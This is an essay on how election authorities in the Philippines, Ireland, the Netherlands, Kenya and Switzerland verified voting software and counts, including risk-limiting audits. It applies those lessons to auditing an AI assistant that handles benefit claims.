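Nobody could reprint 50 million ballots in a week, so Smartmatic changed the machines' settings instead. It recalled 76,000 memory cards, bought 30,000 new ones in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and got nearly all the cards to the polling stations in time. In the rush, many machines went into use without a seal over the card slot. The Carter Center's observers saw no tampering, but a missing seal would have made tampering easier.

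The laboratory was unlikely to find this fault because its review had excluded the ballot-generation software. The mock elections should have revealed it, but they used ballots with a different layout, and nobody checked the machines' totals against those ballots. Poll workers, mostly schoolteachers, found the fault because they used the real ballots and knew the correct totals. A benefits office should likewise repeat a short version of its acceptance test just before launch.

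### Who could open the code?

Comelec opened the code to outsiders in February 2010, on two computers in a room at its headquarters. Reviewers had to sign a confidentiality agreement and could only read the code, with a Smartmatic technician to guide them. According to Goldsmith and Ruthrauff, IT and civil society groups refused these terms and complained that Comelec was showing the code only in pieces. Some also feared that if they found no faults, the public would take that as approval. The political parties did not review the code either. Some later admitted that they had not understood why the review mattered and might have lacked the skills to do it.

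One of the groups, the Center for People Empowerment in Governance (CenPEG), had asked for a copy of the code in May 2009 and then gone to court. The Supreme Court ruled in its favour four months after the election. *Center for People Empowerment in Governance vs. Commission on Elections* (Abad, 2010) found that Comelec had "offered no reason not to comply" with the law. Comelec replied that it had made the code available from the beginning (Supreme Court of the Philippines, *Center for Empowerment in Governance vs. Commission on Elections*, 2011). CenPEG then asked the court to hold Comelec in contempt because of the conditions it had set for the review, which CenPEG had already rejected as useless. The court refused, according to the Inquirer's *SC nixes group's petition to cite Comelec in contempt*. CenPEG could therefore review the code only under those conditions.

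In 2013 a dispute between two companies held up the review of the vote-counting code used in the Philippines. Smartmatic had licensed the software from Dominion Voting Systems, then a Canadian company, and the two were fighting in court over the licence. Comelec, the Philippine election commission, was legally required to open the code, but Dominion owned it. After long negotiations, Comelec offered the code for review on 9 May, four days before the election, which watchdog groups said was too late to be useful. A benefits office would likewise need the developer's agreement before promising parliament access to a model.

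### A new supplier and a new version number

In November 2023 Comelec barred Smartmatic from bidding for the 2025 election, citing a US criminal investigation into purchases for the 2016 one. Several other companies showed interest, but the only bid came from a joint venture between the South Korean company Miru Systems and three Philippine firms. The venture won a contract worth 18 billion pesos, roughly $320 million. The Supreme Court later ruled that Comelec had been wrong to bar Smartmatic before the company had made an offer, but let the new contract stand.

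The Right to Know, Right Now! Coalition's *Procurement law and the Miru JV* examines how Comelec checked its only bidder. Comelec relied on a UN statement to look into reports that Miru's machines had malfunctioned in Iraq, but the statement appears to have said only that the election was generally calm and stable. Procurement rules also require Comelec to check whether a bidder is running late on its current contracts, and it did not do this for Miru. A senior Comelec official told the coalition that the commission "could have done better". Any purchasing officer could have made these checks without reading code.

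Comelec invited watchdogs and IT experts to review Miru's software in October 2024, and its chairman, George Garcia, promised to "involve everybody" (Manila Bulletin's *Miru Systems' software for 2025 polls open for review* (2024)). Some participants in the review told European observers that they had little opportunity to study the code in detail. Pro V&V carried out the international certification. When the tests were about 80 percent complete, its president, Jack Cobb, told reporters that he did not expect to find anything major, GMA News Online reported. He may have had good grounds, but an examiner who publicly predicts the result makes it harder to trust.

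The certification report came out shortly before the election, well after the legal deadline, and Comelec published only one of its six annexes. According to the EU Election Observation Mission's *Philippines 2025 Final Report* (2025), that annex listed a different software version from the one the machines displayed. The audited version was 3.4.0 (digest beginning 3AD9), while the machines ran 3.5.0 (digest beginning 0438), according to CoverStory's *Kontra Daya flags the automated election system used on Election Day*. The day before the vote, the watchdog Kontra Daya demanded to know what had changed and why nobody had told the public (Kontra Daya's *ACMs prone to fraud due to questionable software update* (2025)).

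Comelec answered that the software was the same and had been renamed after it passed the audit (Manila Bulletin, *Comelec addresses voting mismatch other 2025 poll issues*, 2025). On election day, VERA Files' *FACT CHECK* (2025) relied on this answer to rate the claim of a mismatch false. Pro V&V then gave a somewhat different explanation. GMA News Online's *Comelec* reports that the laboratory had reviewed version 3.5, but that its 30 April report was out of date because it omitted changes Miru had submitted on 28 March. Pro V&V had finished with those changes by 9 a.m. the next day, Manila time. It promised a corrected report that would differ only in the file name, version number and digest.

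The two explanations may be compatible. A new version number alone can change the digest if the number is part of the program, and Miru's changes may have been trivial. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the changes altered any votes. Still, anyone could see that the digests differed, and nobody outside Comelec and its contractors could tell whether the difference mattered. Comelec could have avoided the dispute by publishing a correct report in early April. Before paying an auditor, the benefits office should check that the digest in the audit report matches that of the software in use.

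Harold Respicio, a lawyer running for vice-mayor of a northern town, had drawn attention to the mismatch. In January he had published a video in which he claimed to show how to hack the machines, and Comelec responded by filing a criminal complaint against him for "cyber libel", which carries up to eight years in prison. After he won the election, Comelec suspended his proclamation as the winner. Whether or not the video was right, the complaint would discourage the next person who found a fault. A government that relies on outsiders to find its mistakes has to make it safe for them to report faults, even if they turn out to be wrong.

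### Counting the paper

Philippine law also requires a hand count of the ballots from at least one randomly chosen precinct in each congressional district. In 2025 Comelec chose 762 precincts, about three times the minimum. Sixty teams from the education department did the counting (GMA News Online). They began two days after the vote (EU Election Observation Mission, *Preliminary Statement*, 2025). With 723 precincts finished, Comelec reported that the hand count and the machines agreed on 99.997 percent of votes. It attributed a few of the discrepancies to missing ballots, extra ballots and results sent for the wrong precinct (Inquirer, *Midterm poll audit*). In 2013 the two counts agreed on 99.9747 percent of votes in more than 200 precincts (Flores, *Manual audit shows PCOS count 99.97% accurate*, 2013).

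This is better evidence than any of the certificates that the machines counted correctly, because it concerns the actual votes and holds whichever software version was running. The counters also learned that the machines accepted a mark if it filled 15 percent of an oval, which made it easier for a smudge or some dust to be counted as a vote. An early report from the hand count suggested that voters had caused more of the spoiled votes than smudges had (Inquirer's *PPCRV final report for 2025 NLE*).

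The hand count provides less evidence about local races. The sample had 762 precincts, and the Philippines has more than 1,600 cities and towns, so over half of those places had no precinct in the sample. If a fault had affected the mayor's race in one town, the auditors would probably have missed it. Comelec also has to explain results quickly. Its own figures appeared to show 17 million excess votes in the Senate race, and it took until 23 May to explain that the system recorded each spoiled Senate ballot as 12 excess votes. Dividing by 12 gives about 1.4 million spoiled ballots, which is a normal number.

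The voters' receipts were of little use. Some voters said their receipts showed names they had not chosen, and Comelec told them to file a formal complaint. Comelec had no procedure for comparing receipts with the results, so nobody could say how common the problem was.

For the 2028 election, Comelec plans to send the technical requirements to parliament, the state auditor and the main watchdogs for review before it chooses a supplier, according to *Comelec Initiates Bidding for 2028 Automated Election System with Transparency Features* (Damicog, 2026). It is also tightening the rules on who may bid for the contract, which is worth 23 billion pesos according to *Comelec set to bid P23 billion automated voting system* (Boton, 2026). For a regional election in the southern Philippines, Comelec said it would pass local reviewers' comments to the certifying laboratory before certification (GMA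 News Online). In earlier elections, the local review came after certification, so at most it improved the next version, according to the Daily Guardian's *Source Code Review*.

### Ireland and the Netherlands

Ireland bought about 7,500 voting machines from the Dutch company Nedap and its partner Powervote before any independent body had examined the whole system. In March 2004, three months before local and European elections, the government set up a Commission on Electronic Voting led by a judge. In its interim report that April, the commission declined to recommend the system because new versions of the software kept arriving, the commission did not have all the source code, and it had no time to test the final version properly.

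The commission said it had not seen enough to recommend the system, but stressed that it had not found that the system would fail. It put the burden of proof on those who wanted to use the machines. Its second report, in 2006, was fairly positive about the machines themselves, with some modifications, but still rejected the software that managed the election and counted the votes. The government gave up the project in 2009 and sold the machines for scrap in 2012 for about €70,000, having spent more than €50 million.

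The commission's refusal is a good model for a small state, because listing the missing evidence takes less expertise than finding a hidden fault. But the refusal came after the government had paid, which made it expensive. If the government had asked for this evidence before paying, it could have made the supplier provide it or bought nothing.

Most Dutch voters also used Nedap machines. Nedap was a Dutch company, but buying from a domestic supplier did not help the government understand the machines. A commission of inquiry led by Loek Hermans concluded in its 2007 report, *Stemmachines, een verweesd dossier* ("Voting machines, an orphaned file"), that the interior ministry had too little technical knowledge of its own and had come to depend on the suppliers and the testing institute.

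The tests that Dutch law required had not included a serious attempt to cheat. In 2006 a campaign group obtained a Nedap machine and wrote replacement software that moved votes from one party to another. Gonggrijp and Hengeveld (2007) explain in *Studying the Nedap/Groenendaal ES3B voting computer* that someone left alone with the machine for a few minutes could swap the chips that held its program. The group also picked up radio signals several metres away that could reveal how a person was voting. The government withdrew another supplier's machines just before the 2006 election because of such signals. It withdrew approval for the Nedap machines in 2007 and returned to paper and pencil in 2008.

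The campaigners needed one machine, some skill, and freedom to publish. Outsiders can't get a copy of a closed AI model to examine, but a ministry can at least give independent testers accounts on its own system.

### Kenya: when nobody opens the servers

Kenyans vote on paper, and officials count the ballots by hand at each polling station. In the 2017 presidential election, staff sent the results to Nairobi through an electronic system from the French company OT-Morpho. The election commission declared that President Uhuru Kenyatta had won with 54 percent of the vote. The opposition candidate, Raila Odinga, went to the Supreme Court and asked to see the system's records.

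On 28 August the court ordered the commission to give both sides read-only access to its servers and logs, supervised by court-appointed experts. The commission cited security risks and provided only part of the access. The court annulled the election on 1 September, by four votes to two. In its full judgment, the majority held the refusal against the commission. It concluded that either someone had broken into the system and interfered with the data, the commission's own staff had interfered with the data, or the commission had bungled the transmission of results and would not admit it.

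This inference did not show that Kenyatta had lost, and the majority also relied on faults in the paper result forms and in how the commission had checked them. Odinga boycotted the new election in October, so its result did not settle who had won in August. But the judges were able to penalize the withholding of evidence without having to understand the software.

The benefits office could put a similar rule into its contract. If the product company can't produce the logs for a disputed refusal within ten days, the refusal would count as an error, and the company would pay for a caseworker to decide the claim again. This would give the company a reason to keep good records, and the office would not have to prove what the missing logs contained.

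### Switzerland publishes the code

Swiss Post, the national postal company, offered internet voting with software from the Spanish company Scytl. In February 2019, Swiss Post published the source code of a new version and invited researchers to attack the system.

The software shuffled the encrypted votes so that nobody could connect a vote with a voter. It then produced a mathematical proof meant to show that the shuffle had not changed any votes. In March, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague showed that the proof was unsound. An insider who controlled how the system generated certain numbers could replace votes and still produce a proof that passed every check. Other researchers found the same flaw independently.

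Experts had already reviewed the system. Swiss Post said that the error was first found in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it, so part of the failure was not checking the repair. Later that month, researchers found another fault in the part of the system that several cantons were already using, and Swiss Post withdrew it from the next vote.

Publication helped the Australian state of New South Wales, which used Scytl software for its own internet voting. Its election commission confirmed that the first flaw affected its system as well. The commission had paid for private reviews. In one of these, DemTech's *Source Code Review Report*, the reviewers had to work out whether they had received the code the commission was using, and concluded only that this was "likely but not certain". The NSW Electoral Commission's *Code Review Report* advised the commission to require Scytl to supply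 a version that reviewers could build without extra work.

Publishing code works when enough skilled people want to read it. Cryptographers will study a national voting system without pay, but few are likely to volunteer to read a benefits assistant's standing instructions. A small state that publishes those instructions might still hear from welfare lawyers and claimants' groups, who know the rules and can read the instructions because they are written in plain language.

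### Checking the result without trusting the software

Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer, and John Wack of NIST proposed a different aim in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (2006). A system is software-independent if an undetected fault in its software, whether accidental or malicious, can't change the outcome without leaving a trace that somebody could find. In the strong form, officials can also recover the right outcome without holding the election again.

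The Philippine machines can meet this standard because voters mark the paper themselves and officials keep it. Touchscreen voting without a paper record doesn't meet it, because a fault could change both the vote and the only record of it. Philippine voters abroad may lose this protection. In 2025 nearly all 1.2 million of them could vote only online, and some were surprised that the platform did not confirm whom they had voted for. Comelec plans to move overseas voting entirely online in 2028 (Damicog, 2026, *Comelec Plans Full Internet Voting for Overseas Filipinos in 2028 Elections*).

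Paper records make a fault detectable, but only if someone checks them. A risk-limiting audit is a procedure for deciding how many ballots to check. Its risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong winner. If the limit is 5 percent and the announced winner actually lost, the audit has at least a 95 percent chance of leading to a full hand count, which corrects the result.

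*BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012) describes a method that needs little more than a calculator. Suppose the machines report 55 percent for candidate A and 45 percent for candidate B. The auditors start with the number 1 and draw ballots at random, multiplying the number by 1.1 for each ballot for A and by 0.9 for each ballot for B. They stop and confirm the result when the number reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit of 5 percent. A sample of 600 ballots that splits 330 to 270 brings it to about 20.2. If the candidates had tied, the number would have at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20. Until it does, the auditors keep drawing, if necessary until they have counted every ballot.

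The average sample needed, when the reported result is correct, is approximately:

2 × ln(1 / risk limit) ÷ margin²

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the margin is the winner's lead as a share of the votes. For a 5 percent risk limit, ln(20) is about 3, so an audit needs on average 6 ÷ 0.01, or about 600 ballots, when the margin is 10 percent, and 6 ÷ 0.0004, or about 15,000, when it is 2 percent. The more exact formula in *BRAVO* gives about 608 and 15,030. Some audits need many more ballots than the average. With a 10 percent margin, about one in ten would need 1,200 or more.

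Auditors can check far fewer ballots if the machine records how it read each one and they can match each record to its paper ballot. They then compare the two directly. The last column of the table uses the method in Lindeman and Stark's *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-limiting Audits* (2012) and assumes that the auditors find no errors.

| Margin | Ballots needed, drawing at random | Ballots needed, comparing each with the machine's record |
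|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 150 | 31 |
| 10 percent | 600 | 62 |
| 5 percent | 2,400 | 125 |
| 2 percent | 15,000 | 311 |
| 1 percent | 60,000 | 623 |

The sample size depends on the margin of victory and hardly at all on the number of voters. A sample of 15,000 is a tiny share of the some 56 million ballots in the Philippines. In a country where 20,000 people vote, a close race would mean counting most of the ballots by hand, but a country that size can finish that in a day or two.

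The Philippine hand count is a random check, but it isn't risk-limiting, because it covers a fixed number of precincts no matter how close the race is. It also samples whole precincts, where neighbours often vote alike, so 700 ballots from one precinct give less information about the national vote than 700 drawn individually from across the country. Any audit of this kind also depends on the paper ballots, so if someone replaces them before the auditors arrive, the auditors will check the machine count against the wrong ballots.

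### From ballots to benefit decisions

A marked ballot records the voter's choice before the machine reads it. Most administrative decisions have no such record of the right answer. The benefits office has a claim file, but somebody has to work out the right decision from it. The state has to create its own record through an outcome audit, in which caseworkers decide a sample of claims again.

This works only if the office has a record of the facts that the assistant didn't write. Suppose the assistant interviews the widow by chat and leaves her husband's death out of its summary. If the office keeps only the summary, a second caseworker will read it and refuse her again. The office would be in the same position as a state whose touchscreen voting machines keep no paper record. It therefore needs to keep her own words and her original documents where neither the assistant nor its supplier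 can change them.

The decision letter can serve as her receipt. If it lists the facts behind the refusal, such as her income, household and the dates, she can spot a mistake that no auditor would know about. The Philippine receipts had little value because nobody collected the complaints. The office would need to give claimants a simple way to report wrong facts and have a clerk count the reports by type, since twenty letters with the same error point to a fault in the system.

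The office can also copy the rule that a bad sample leads to a larger one. It could decide in advance that if more than 15 of the first 150 refusals turn out to be wrong, the team will check another 300, and if those are as bad, it will review every refusal that year. Managers then can't stop the audit if the results are embarrassing. The office should draw the sample after the decisions are final, using a method outsiders can watch, so that neither the staff nor the supplier knows which cases to handle with extra care.

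An election audit, though, can ignore errors that don't change the winner, but every wrong refusal leaves a family without its housing support, even when only 3 percent of refusals are wrong. The office therefore can't use the ballot formula to decide how many claims to check. The right number depends on how precisely it needs to know its error rate. Even a good sample reveals only the wrong refusals it contains, and the office will find the others only through complaints, appeals or a full review.

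Caseworkers also disagree with each other more than ballot counters do, so auditors may have to record some cases as disputed instead of marking every case right or wrong.

Some questions people ask an AI assistant have no single right answer. A claimant may ask how to raise rent arrears with her landlord, or whether to take a training course now or wait until her son starts school. Two good caseworkers could give her different advice. An auditor can still check whether a reply contains a false statement, omits a deadline or sends her to an office that has closed, and whether people who write in a minority language get equally full answers. But an error rate for the advice as a whole would mean little without a correct reply to compare it with. The office should mark factual answers and open-ended advice separately in its logs, and calculate error rates only for the factual answers.
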